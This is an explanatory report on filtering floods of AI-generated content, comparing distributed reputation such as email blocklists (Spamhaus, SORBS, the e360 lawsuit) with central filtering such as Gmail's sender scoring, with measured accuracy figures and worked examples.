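# Distributed reputation and central filtering against floods of AI-generated content

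## The flood of AI-generated content and two ways to filter it

An AI content flood occurs when machine-generated text, music, images, video or computer code arrives faster than the people or systems receiving it can review it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce such material in seconds at almost no cost, but a person still needs about as long as before to read or check it. One way to filter the material is central filtering, in which one organisation uses its own rules and classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to decide what reaches users on its service, as a mail provider does with its spam folder. Another is distributed reputation, in which many independent parties judge sources and each recipient chooses whose judgements to use, much as neighbours warn one another about a bad builder.

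Many institutions never built a defence against high volumes of submissions, because a short story or a court filing took hours to write, which limited how many people sent in. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions because so many were machine-generated. As far as its editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's story guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output. The 2026 essay *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, describes the same strain on newspapers' letters pages, legislators' offices and courts. Clarkesworld later reopened, and its editors now rely on distinguishing human-written stories from machine-generated ones.

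*More Versus Better* (2026), by *Organization Science* editors Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher in the two years after December 2023 than in the two years before, about double the increase during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI-assisted manuscripts account for the growth, since the number with little or no AI writing fell over the same period. The editors wrote that "the humans are getting tired." Reviewers are volunteers, and their number does not grow with submissions.

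### How much there is

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated depend heavily on what one counts. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted new pages. They took the earliest archived copy of pages that the Internet Archive had stored between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025 the detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

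The share is lower across the web as a whole, much of which predates ChatGPT. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web, and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so the second figure covers only the newer pages that do.

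Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, went furthest in correcting for detectors' mistakes. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and used crawls from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flagged human text. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Their figure for English-only pages is 32.8%, three times that of Bestvater and colleagues from the same archive a month earlier. Part of the gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text and adjusted for AI text that the detectors missed. It is much more certain that the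 share is rising than how large it is.

AI-generated content is also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues estimated 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for .gov pages, and 27.5% for the least-linked websites against 11.6% for the most-linked. All these figures are for text. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites another common statistic, that automated programs made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. That figure counts visits by machines and doesn't show who wrote the pages.

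### Who judges and who enforces

Central filtering and distributed reputation each involve two decisions that different parties can make: how to judge an item or its source, and whether to hide, block or demote the item based on that judgement. Friedman and Resnick (2001) made this distinction in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, where a website can publish records of its members' behaviour and let other members decide how to act on them.

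Social platforms now combine the two decisions in several ways. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists measures that platforms had taken by August 2026 against low-quality AI output, popularly called "slop". The table below shows three of them, with a subscription blocklist in the remaining cell.

| | The service enforces | Each recipient enforces |
|---|---|---|
| **One organisation judges** | Snapchat stops recommending wholly AI-generated videos | Pinterest lets users limit AI-generated content in their own feeds |
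| **Many parties judge** | LinkedIn takes users' reports of slop comments | A user subscribes to blocklists that other people maintain |

The lower left cell includes some very large systems. One company can compute a score for every sender from millions of users' reports and alone decide how to use the score. PageRank, the link-based score on which Google built its search engine, also relies on one party to combine judgements from many people, in this case site owners. It rates a website by the number and importance of the sites that link to it, so a link from a widely linked site counts for more.

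The lower right cell is distributed reputation proper. Its simplest tool is the blocklist, a shared list of sources to refuse. An allowlist names the only sources to accept. In a web of trust, people vouch for others and trust passes along the links, so someone may accept a stranger because a friend's friend knows her. On the social network Bluesky, services called labelers attach labels to posts or accounts, and subscribers can use the labels to hide those posts or accounts. *Possible routes for distributed anti-abuse systems* (Lemmer-Webber, 2017) is a survey by a developer of standards for linking independent social networks. It covers blocklists, webs of trust and more exotic ideas, such as charging senders for each message, and describes none of them as proven.

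Reputation systems usually rate the source of content, while detectors analyze the content itself. A detector can assess a song from an unknown source, but detection gets harder as AI-generated songs improve. A reputation system doesn't need to analyze the song, but it does need someone to have dealt with the source before.

### What a filter is looking for

People complain about AI content for three reasons: a machine made it, it is bad, or it deceives its audience. A filter that is good at catching content with one of these problems may be poor at catching content with another.

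After ChatGPT's release, the editors of *Organization Science* rejected 69.6% of manuscripts with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, against 43.7% of those with little or no AI writing. They probably did not recognise the AI text as such. Heavy AI use is therefore some evidence of lower quality, but it would be a poor rule for rejecting papers. Refusing all 473 mostly-AI manuscripts would have excluded 15 that the editors thought worth revising, and it would have let through 1,204 manuscripts with little or no AI writing that they rejected without review. Manuscripts with light AI use (a detector score between 15% and 30%) did slightly better than those with none, though the difference could be due to chance. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant, which suggests that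 the link has more to do with who uses AI heavily than with what AI does to a given paper.

Low quality is itself hard to define. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors to mark up news articles and short answers to search queries. The three editors in the main round often highlighted the same passages as faulty, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop hardly more often than they would by chance. Their pairwise scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa runs low when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a measure that allows for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. Human writing can also read as slop. If trained editors disagree this much, a single quality threshold for millions of users will strike many of them as wrong, which is an argument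 for letting recipients choose their own judges.

In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 75.1% of US respondents leaned towards agreeing that they met more false information online as AI content spread. The researchers then had 50 people fact-check claims from the websites they had sampled, and found no significant correlation between a month's share of AI text and its share of refuted claims. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result doesn't support using AI origin as a proxy for falsehood. AI-written sites did, however, resemble one another more in meaning and were far more cheerful.

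Deception about authorship troubles legislators' offices most. A citizen who uses a chatbot to put a real grievance into good English misleads nobody about the grievance, but a lobbyist who sends one opinion under a hundred names commits fraud, even if people type every letter. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* draws the line between these two cases. Google took a related position on search in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), which introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse". The rule covers masses of pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings and give users little, "no matter how it's created".

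### False positives, capture and evasion

Whatever a filter looks for, it can shut out the wrong people, come under the wrong control, or let attackers through.

Capture means that a few parties whose interests differ from users' gain control over who gets through. Central filtering concentrates control from the start, so the risk depends on whether the organisation's interests match its users'. Hutchinson notes that the platforms now restricting AI posts also encourage people to make them. Control in distributed systems can become concentrated too. Lemmer-Webber asked what the point would be if everyone ended up screening content against one "mega-node". If every recipient chooses the same list, its maintainer has nearly the power of a platform, often with less money and no staff to handle complaints.

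As Fortune (2025) observed, a detector is useful only if people can access it, but that access also lets anyone revise a text until it passes. Reputation systems are instead vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one actor creates many fake identities to gain influence. Simple vote counting cannot prevent this when anyone can create unlimited identities. Some systems therefore start with a set of trusted accounts, called seeds, and compute trust in everyone else from them. The attacker then has to deceive or bribe an honest member into vouching for a fake identity, which creates a link called an attack edge.

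Filters also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. A false positive wrongly blocks wanted or legitimate material, or an honest person, while a false negative lets unwanted material through. How much a detector's false positives matter depends on the share of synthetic (machine-made) material in the stream, which the detector does not control. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and screens 1,000,000 uploads.

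| Share of uploads that are synthetic | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 380,000 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 16.7% |

Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. If 40% of a million items are synthetic, it makes 380,000 correct flags and 6,000 wrong ones, so about 1.6% of its flags are wrong. If only 5% are synthetic, it makes 47,500 correct flags and 9,500 wrong ones, so one flag in six is wrong. For a synthetic share *p*, the share of flags that are wrong is 0.01(1 − *p*) / [0.01(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*]. At about 1% synthetic, half of all flags are wrong. Based on estimates by Visokay and colleagues, about 2.5% of this detector's flags would be wrong on .com pages and almost 15% on .gov pages, where the synthetic share is lower.

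The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that its free detector flagged around 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. Nearly all of those flags must have been wrong, which is close to the extreme case. Detectors' error rates also vary with the product, the language and the length of the text, so errors will affect some people more than others. Even at a uniform 1% error rate, a person who uploads 100 pieces of her own work would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

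Correctly detecting AI-written text can still lead to rejecting the wrong papers. Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) imagines a conference at which 40% of authors think for themselves and do much of their own writing, 40% leave both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A near-perfect detector would flag the last two groups, so a third of the flagged papers would contain their authors' own thinking. If the organisers consider a wrongful rejection twice as bad as letting a poor paper in, rejecting every flagged paper is worthwhile only when more than two thirds of them leave both the thinking and the writing to AI. At this conference the proportion is exactly two thirds. If the group with their own ideas and AI prose grew from 20% to 25%, and the group who write for themselves shrank to match, the proportion would fall to 0.62,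 too low to reject on the flag alone. Hullman chose the shares for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

The corresponding error in a reputation system is to distrust honest newcomers because nobody knows them. Friedman and Resnick showed why this error is hard to avoid. In their model, players repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each may cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but taking a new name is free. If names were permanent, full cooperation could last, with players punishing whoever cheated in the previous round and treating everyone else well, including newcomers. With free names this fails, because cheaters can return under new names and be treated well as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that once players make even occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor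 treatment until they have a record.

The two errors therefore affect different people. The imaginary detector wrongly flags one human upload in a hundred, whoever sent it. A strict reputation system lets established members through but turns away every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick noted that entry fees would let newcomers earn trust at once, but would keep out people for whom membership is worth less than the fee. They also proposed a certificate that gives each person one unreplaceable pseudonym per community, not linked to their real name. It anticipates what later writers call a personhood credential, digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing who. Members could then risk treating newcomers well, since a cheat could not return under a second name.

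## Email blocklists run by volunteers and small organisations

Email was flooded with spam decades before today's chatbots existed, because sending a million advertisements costs little more than sending one. Mail server administrators responded by sharing lists of the machines that spam came from. Volunteers, non-profits and small companies compile these lists, and each administrator chooses which to apply. Email blocklists are therefore one of the longest-running trials of distributed reputation, and researchers have measured them repeatedly.

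### How a mail server checks a blocklist

Administrators call such a list a DNSBL because mail servers consult it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. *HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. When someone sends an email, her provider's outgoing server connects to the recipient's incoming server, and the connection reveals the outgoing server's numeric address. Before accepting the message, the incoming server reverses the order of the four numbers in that address, adds the blocklist's name at the end, and looks up the result as if it were a website's name. To check 192.0.2.44, it looks up 44.2.0.192 followed by the name of the list.

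If the lookup returns an address, the sender is on the list, and the address is a code for the reason. On the lists of Spamhaus, the most widely used operator, 127.0.0.2 means a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 means a machine infected with malicious software. If the lookup returns a "no such name" error, the sender is not on the list.

The incoming server can then refuse the message and return a bounce notice, which often names the blocklist, or it can treat the listing as one piece of evidence among several. SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, adds up points from many tests and by default classes a message as spam when the total passes 5.0. A server that refuses a listed sender outright doesn't need to examine the message text, so better prose from a chatbot doesn't help a spammer get past it.

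Operators find spammers mainly with spam traps, email addresses that no real person uses. Some traps are new, and others are old addresses whose owners abandoned them. Operators put them where address-harvesting programs will find them but people won't, such as in the source code of web pages. Anyone who writes to one has therefore probably harvested or bought a list of addresses. Honest people write to traps too, for example by mistyping an address. Customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, sent 187,990 messages to Spamhaus's traps in 15 months.

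Most entries expire. When Li and colleagues got their own test servers listed, SpamCop removed them after three days, Spamhaus after seven and the slowest operator after 30. Most operators also accept requests for early removal, but on very different terms. The Passive Spam Block List lets anyone remove any address for any reason. Another operator, S5h, accepts requests only from the listed address itself, which excludes hosting customers because they do not control the server they share.

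### From open relays to hijacked computers

Early spammers used open relays, mail servers that forwarded messages for anyone. These had fixed addresses, so they were easy to list. Michelle Sullivan, an Australian, started a blocklist named after them, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System (SORBS), in 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ).

Spammers then moved to home computers they had infected, whose addresses change often, and the lists grew enormously in response. *Detecting Gray in Black and White* (Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2010) reports that in August 2009 Spamhaus had one list of 2 million spammers' addresses, another of 7.3 million addresses, and a third of 552 million, about one in eight of all possible addresses in IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address. Most addresses on the third list had never sent spam, but internet providers had declared them to be home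 connections, which have no reason to send mail directly.

Most blocklists do not last. Li and colleagues collected the names of 946 from public websites and found that only 126 still worked. Proofpoint, the security company that owned SORBS, closed it on 5 June 2024 after weighing what it called the service's sustainability. Heise's *Blocked out* reported that mail administrators feared that spammers, who had been interested in SORBS for years, might take it over.

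An abandoned list can do harm even if nobody takes it over. When the MegaRBL list's domain name expired in November 2016, changes to its DNS records briefly put every address in the world on the list, according to the monitoring service HetrixTools. Any server still using MegaRBL to block mail would have rejected all incoming mail during that time.

### The 2008 accuracy study

The fullest published test of blocklists is *Shades of Grey* (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, 2008), from the University of Michigan. The study captured all email entering or leaving an academic network of more than 7,000 machines for about 10 days in June 2008. Of the 1,074,508 messages delivered, roughly 80% were spam. The researchers checked whether each message's sender was on any of four blocklists.

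To decide which messages really were spam, they used SpamAssassin. They first tested it on four mailboxes that their owners had sorted by hand, about 26,000 messages in all. At the default threshold it wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the legitimate mail and missed 4% to 6% of the spam. Using it as the reference, they got these results for the blocklists:

| Blocklist | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | Legitimate senders' addresses wrongly listed | Spam missed |
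|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures matters because small senders were listed far more often than large ones. Ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail, and few such large senders were listed, so the rate per message was low. A mail server run for a club or a small firm was far more likely to be listed than the figure of 0.6% or 2.3% would imply, although some of the small "legitimate" senders were probably spammers that SpamAssassin had missed.

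SORBS was the exception on large senders, having listed six of Google's mail servers, which sent the network a significant amount of legitimate mail. The researchers noticed that Gmail left the sender's IP address out of messages written on its website, so a list operator who received spam from a Gmail user could not single out that user. They said this might be why SORBS listed the servers, but they weren't sure.

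The lists overlapped much more on spam than on legitimate mail. Spamhaus and SpamCop both caught 57% of the spam, but they rarely flagged the same legitimate message. An administrator could therefore cut false positives by refusing only senders that appeared on two lists, but would miss more spam. Refusing senders on any of the three larger lists would still have let through 21% of the spam.

### Did the reference filter share the lists' mistakes?

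SpamAssassin can consult blocklists, and Sinha and colleagues do not say whether they turned those tests off. If the tests were on, a legitimate message from a listed sender would have earned points for the listing and might have been classed as spam, in which case the results would not have counted the listing as a false positive.

A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that something like this happened. SpamAssassin missed about 5% of spam in the hand-sorted mailboxes. If it did the same on the live network, where 80% of mail was spam, then about a fifth of the mail it passed as legitimate was really spam. If Spamhaus had listed the senders of this missed spam as often as it listed other spammers, it would have seemed to block about 13% of the "legitimate" mail, but the measured figure was 0.6%.

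One explanation is that a listing had already pushed such messages over SpamAssassin's threshold. Spam that gets past a filter may also tend to come from senders that the lists miss too, or SpamAssassin may have done better on the live network than on the mailboxes.

The effect of the threshold supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. When the researchers raised it from 5.0 to 5.5, Spamhaus's apparent false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0% and SpamCop's from 2.3% to 5.7%. Many messages from listed senders must therefore have scored only just enough to count as spam, as they would if the listing had supplied some of the points. But a higher threshold also makes SpamAssassin miss more real spam, and an increase of about one percentage point in missed spam would account for the whole rise.

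If the bias exists, it makes the blocklists look better on both measures, because spam that neither the lists nor the filter recognised also dropped out of the count. The finding about SORBS still looks sound, because an independent tracker's 2007 article, *SORBS*, had reported false positives of 7.9% to 11.1% on mail that its author had signed up to receive. That measurement did not rely on a filter to classify the mail.

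### Later measurements

Rossow and colleagues compared blocklists with an allowlist, so they didn't need a reference filter. For 20 days in August 2009 they checked four blocklists against about 12,000 addresses that a large anti-spam company considered legitimate. On average, 6.3% of these addresses appeared on at least one blocklist, mostly on Spamhaus's very large list of home connections.

Some of these conflicts were mistakes, but many addresses did send both kinds of mail. Spammers had stolen the passwords of honest customers or opened accounts with free mail services. Some users forwarded all their mail from one account to another, which made the first provider look like the source of the spam it passed on. Rossow and colleagues tried to sort the conflicting addresses automatically into good and bad, and concluded that this could not reasonably be done without an expert's knowledge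 of each sender.

More recent figures come mostly from tests of products that combine a blocklist with other tools. Miller (2022), in *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?*, reported that Spamhaus's paid service caught 99.54% of spam in a test by the security publication Virus Bulletin, while its free service caught 72.22%. The article appeared on the website of Spamhaus's commercial arm and promoted the paid service. In another, undated Virus Bulletin test, the paid service combined with SpamAssassin caught 99.3% of spam, with no false positives apart from 2.7% of newsletters. These results are weak evidence of how well a blocklist works alone, but they suggest that the free service has improved little on the 64% that Sinha and colleagues measured 14 years earlier.

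The German software company Intra2net has a better way to decide which messages are spam when it tests blocklists. According to its *Data Processing and Interpretation*, it runs every blocklist on the real mail of a few business customers and counts a message as spam if the recipient has filed it in the spam folder. This works better because a filter ought to match the recipient's idea of spam. The sample is small, though, and comes only from Central Europe.

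### How spammers get past the lists

Sinha and colleagues found that the spam no list caught came from 67,442 outside sources, only 100 of which sent 20 messages or more. Between 80% and 90% of the sources (the paper gives both figures) appeared on the network for a single second. An operator can list a machine only after it has hit a trap or drawn a complaint, so a hijacked computer that sends a few messages and stops will often be gone before it is listed. However, the study covered only one network, and some of these machines may have been sending to others for hours.

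Spammers can now rent this kind of dispersal through residential proxies, services that relay traffic through ordinary people's home connections. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through these proxies and found that receiving servers refused 76% of the attempts. The servers cited a blocklist in about 30% of refusals and the content of the message in 69%. The other 24% of attempts delivered 104,299 emails to nearly 940,000 recipients. Content filtering, which accounted for more than twice as many refusals as blocklists, is the part of the defence that better-written spam could weaken.

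A spammer can also take over IP addresses with a clean record. In December 2026 a network posing as the Japanese telecoms company NTT announced itself to the rest of the internet as the route to about 150,000 addresses it did not own, including two large ranges belonging to the engineering company Siemens (Touil, 2026, *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network*). Spamhaus listed all of them. Such a listing protects recipients, but it applies to the addresses, which the hijackers can abandon and Siemens cannot.

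Even an accurate listing may only move the abuse elsewhere. Suresh Ramasubramanian wrote in August 2026 on a RIPE (2026) mailing list for European network operators that abusers put addresses on an email blocklist to other uses, such as farming fake accounts or sending spam through social media and messaging services.

The lists are also open to attack. Li and colleagues ran tests using only their own servers and showed that an outsider can trick 14 blocklist operators into listing an innocent mail server. They warned all 14, and five acknowledged the problem. Two of those five, SpamCop and Mailspike, said the cost made it hard to fix.

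### Neighbours, fees and a disputed measurement

Some operators list more than the spammer's own addresses. UCEPROTECT publishes separate lists of single addresses, blocks of addresses and entire networks. In the 2000s the operators of a list called APEWS would add most or all of a provider's addresses after a few spam messages from them. The argument for this is that a spammer who loses one rented address can rent the one next to it, and only the provider can remove them. Blocking the provider's other customers gives it a reason to do so. But those customers have done nothing wrong and have no power over the spammer, and the pressure works only because it hurts them.

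Such cases still occur, whether or not the operator intends to apply pressure. *Scaleway Hosting Email Hit by Spamhaus SBL Listings* (Touil, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Spamhaus had listed several address ranges of the French hosting company Scaleway, which worsened email delivery for some web-hosting customers with dedicated addresses. The widest lists covered whole countries. SDSC's (2008) comparison of blocklists included one whose codes gave the sender's country, with entries for China, Turkey, Russia and Brazil.

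Fees for removal have caused nearly as much resentment. Li and colleagues found that three of the 29 operators they studied, including UCEPROTECT, charge up to $500 for early removal. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), which was backed by a research group on spam, is the closest thing the field has to a code of conduct. According to Virus Bulletin's summary, *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012), it advises operators to publish their criteria and answer removal requests quickly, and administrators to avoid lists that charge for removal, since such fees invite accusations of blackmail and extortion. Nobody can enforce this advice, and 3,304 domains still relied on UCEPROTECT in Li and colleagues' data, which end in 2023.

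Outsiders also have difficulty checking a blocklist when its operator objects. The article *SORBS* describes a tracker that had monitored the SORBS blocklist since March 2007 and published the list's false positive rate. SORBS's operator disputed the method and stated that SORBS could feed the tracker false or different data. On 9 July 2007, false positives abruptly disappeared from the results, and the share of spam caught fell from 50–56% to about 18%. The article could not establish whether SORBS had cut its list drastically for everyone or was giving different answers only to the tracker.

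SORBS and the tracker disagreed partly about what counts as an error. Some of the false positives were emails from the retailer Overstock. The tracker had bought pillows from the company and signed up for its emails, so for that recipient, blocking them was clearly a mistake. SORBS considered Overstock a spammer that mailed thousands of people who had never asked for its emails. Both could be right, because the same sender can be welcome to one recipient and a nuisance to another, and a list of addresses cannot record the difference. SORBS also complained that the tracker would not reveal which addresses had produced the false positives. The tracker replied that an operator could then remove just those addresses and leave the rest of the list as bad as before. Operators keep their spam traps secret for much the same reason.

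### e360 v. Spamhaus

The best-known lawsuit against a blocklist operator ended with an award of three dollars. e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing company, sent bulk email for other businesses. Spamhaus put it on its list of known spammers, and in 2006 e360 sued for defamation and for interference with its contracts and prospective business. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, first objected that the American court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its answer and said it would not defend the case. The court entered a default judgment and initially awarded e360 $11,715,000, based on a sworn statement by its owner, David Linhardt.

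Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. The appeals court let the default judgment stand but sent the question of damages back to the lower court. After a trial, that court awarded $27,002, made up of $27,000 for one month's payments from three lost customers and a dollar for each of the other two claims.

Hamilton (2011) explains in his opinion for the appeals court, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, why even $27,000 was too much. That amount was revenue, and e360 had offered no evidence of how much of it would have been profit. Its other evidence had failed. Linhardt's estimate of his losses had gone from $11.7 million to $135 million, then to $122 million and finally to $30 million, and the trial judge had found him not credible. The court ordered an award of one dollar on each claim.

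Because Spamhaus lost by default, no court decided whether it was right to list e360, or whether a wrongly listed company can sue. But the case shows how vulnerable a small operator is to lawsuits. Spamhaus (2011) blamed its early trouble on a procedural mistake by its first law firm, and it won the appeals only because a large Chicago firm, Jenner & Block, took the case for free.

### Is a blocklist only an opinion?

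Operators' standard reply to complaints about false positives is that they publish an opinion, which any mail server is free to ignore. Hamilton's opinion supports them on the facts, noting that Spamhaus "itself did not actually block any email". Spamhaus gave its list away on the internet, and the providers that used it did the blocking.

Mail administrators can drop most blocklists if they dislike the results. Li and colleagues followed 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular email services and websites for two months and found that 77% appeared on at least one blocklist. Email kept working because few recipients use most of those lists. Many administrators had evidently dropped SORBS over its false positives, as only 2,466 domains in the researchers' data still cited it.

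Li and colleagues studied 190 million bounce notices that Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. Servers for 307,244 domains had cited a blocklist when they refused a message, and more than 90% of these domains used Spamhaus. Of the 100 busiest recipient domains, 53 cited a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. Some servers do not name the list they use, so these counts are minimums. When the researchers sent mail to 15 popular email providers from a listed server of their own, seven refused more than 99% of it. A company on Spamhaus's list can't reach a large part of the people it writes to, even though each refusal is voluntary.

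Email recipients usually don't choose the blocklist either. Microsoft's Outlook service handled mail for 60% of the domains that cited a blocklist, so one company made the choice for about 186,000 domains. Users of some social networks can subscribe to a blocklist or leave it, but email users seldom know which list their provider applies. Nearly 95% of the domains relied on a single list, so they had no second list to help correct its mistakes.

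Some listings cause a domain's owner to lose their website as well as their email. Four of the companies that administer web domain endings, such as .xyz and .online, delete newly registered domains that appear on blocklists, mostly Spamhaus's. For 11 endings, they deleted more than half of the listed domains.

Spamhaus also sets rules for senders who have never been on its lists. Dobler (2026) reported in *Spamhaus verlangt von jeder sendenden IP gültiges Reverse-DNS* that since November 2026 it has required every IP address that sends mail to have a valid DNS record naming the machine behind it. The rule is sensible, and well-run servers have such a record anyway, but it applies to email in general and was made by an organisation that no sender elected and few can safely ignore.

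Administrators were free to choose their blocklists, and their choices concentrated power in Spamhaus. In 2008 it caught nearly twice as much spam as SORBS and wrongly flagged only a fraction as much legitimate mail, so an administrator comparing the two had little reason to choose SORBS. At least in this case, free choice favoured the more accurate list and gave it a position close to that of a central filter.

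## Spam filtering by Gmail and other large mailbox providers

A large mailbox provider such as Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook or Yahoo Mail handles mail for hundreds of millions of people and, unlike a blocklist operator, enforces its own judgements. Gmail still relies on reputation, because much of its evidence about senders comes from users who click "Report spam" or "Not spam", but Google alone decides how to use those clicks.

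### Proving who sent a message

Anyone can put any address in an email's "From" line, so a provider that keeps records on senders must first check that the address is genuine. Most of this checking relies on standards that use DNS records published by the domain's owner. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the record lists the servers that may send the domain's mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the record holds a public key. The sending server signs each message with the matching private key, and the receiving server uses the public key to check the signature.

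A fraudster can pass both SPF and DKIM with his own domain while the "From" line shows a bank's domain. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by tying the domain that SPF or DKIM has confirmed to the one the reader sees, as Word to the Wise's *Domain Reputation* explains. In the DMARC record, the domain's owner also specifies whether receiving servers should treat mail that fails as usual, quarantine it or reject it.

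A sender who passes all three checks may still be a spammer. Singaraju and Kang (2007) noted in *RepuScore* that spammers were early adopters of authentication. The checks stop a spammer from using another domain's good reputation, so that a record of past behaviour is attached to the right domain. A new domain has no record, so choosing its first score raises Friedman and Resnick's problem of cheap pseudonyms, with domains in place of usernames.

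### From clicks to a score

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes Google's method. Few domains published SPF records at the time, so for the others Google guessed whether the sending server belonged to the domain. With these guesses included, Google could confirm the sending domain for about 74% of legitimate mail and 40% of spam. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarises the paper for a mailing list.

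Each confirmed domain gets a score from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam), based on users' clicks and the filter's past verdicts on the domain's mail. Most domains score near 0 or 100. In Metro's example, Gmail sends mail from a domain below 5 straight to the spam folder, delivers mail from a domain above 80, and passes everything in between to a statistical filter that examines the message. eBay's reputation under DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM, was 98.2, high enough for its mail to skip the statistical filter.

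The filter for the middle group learns its rules from examples. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes an algorithm that weighs a huge number of features, which could include every short sequence of words in every language. The examples come from users, who, according to the paper, only click when the filter has made a mistake, so Google has to guess which of the unmarked messages it classified correctly. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies will look like legitimate mail, and a careless engineer would train the filter to let them in.

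Taylor and colleagues define spam as anything the user doesn't want. Under this definition, Gmail can handle senders like Overstock, about which SORBS and its tracker disagreed, by applying each user's clicks to her own mailbox and also counting them towards the sender's general score.

The 2006 design seems to have lasted. Google engineer Brandon Long wrote in a mailing-list thread, *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), that Gmail had since added reputations for many more features and some machine learning for unusual cases, but that Taylor would still recognise the design. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the same main inputs: the sender's IP address and domain, authentication for bulk senders, and what users do with the mail.

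### How a score falls

Google keeps its present formula secret, but the one in *RepuScore* shows how such a score behaves. Each day's score is a weighted average of the previous day's score and the share of the day's mail that was good:

new score = *a* × old score + (1 − *a*) × (good messages ÷ all messages)

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that a bookshop sending 10,000 messages a day has a score of 0.95. The bookshop then buys a list of addresses from a broker and starts emailing strangers, who report its mail as spam in growing numbers.

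| Day | Messages counted as spam | Share of good messages | Score at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

With Metro's example cut-offs, the bookshop's mail stops going automatically to the inbox after the second day. If the bookshop drops the bought list and 95% of its mail is good again from day 5, its score takes three days to rise back above 0.80. A higher *a* makes the score steadier. With *a* at 0.9, the bookshop would have stayed above 0.80 until the fourth day. This steadiness protects an honest sender from one bad mailing, but it also gives a spammer who has taken over a respectable domain more time to use it.

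Gmail counts its filter's verdicts as well as users' complaints in the second column of the table. Once a sender's score drops into the middle range, the filter examines its mail and marks some of it as spam, and those verdicts lower the score further. Taylor argued that the score would recover because users who disagreed would take the messages out of the spam folder. But Taylor and colleagues also wrote that many users hardly ever look there. A sender with few readers, or with readers who don't check the folder, could therefore keep a low score without anyone deliberately deciding that it should.

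### Why Google keeps the scores secret

Google doesn't sort users' spam folders with the least spammy messages first, although this would make wrongly filtered messages easier to find. Taylor and colleagues explain that spammers send test messages to their own accounts and could use the order to learn which version came closest to getting through. A score on each message would help them in the same way.

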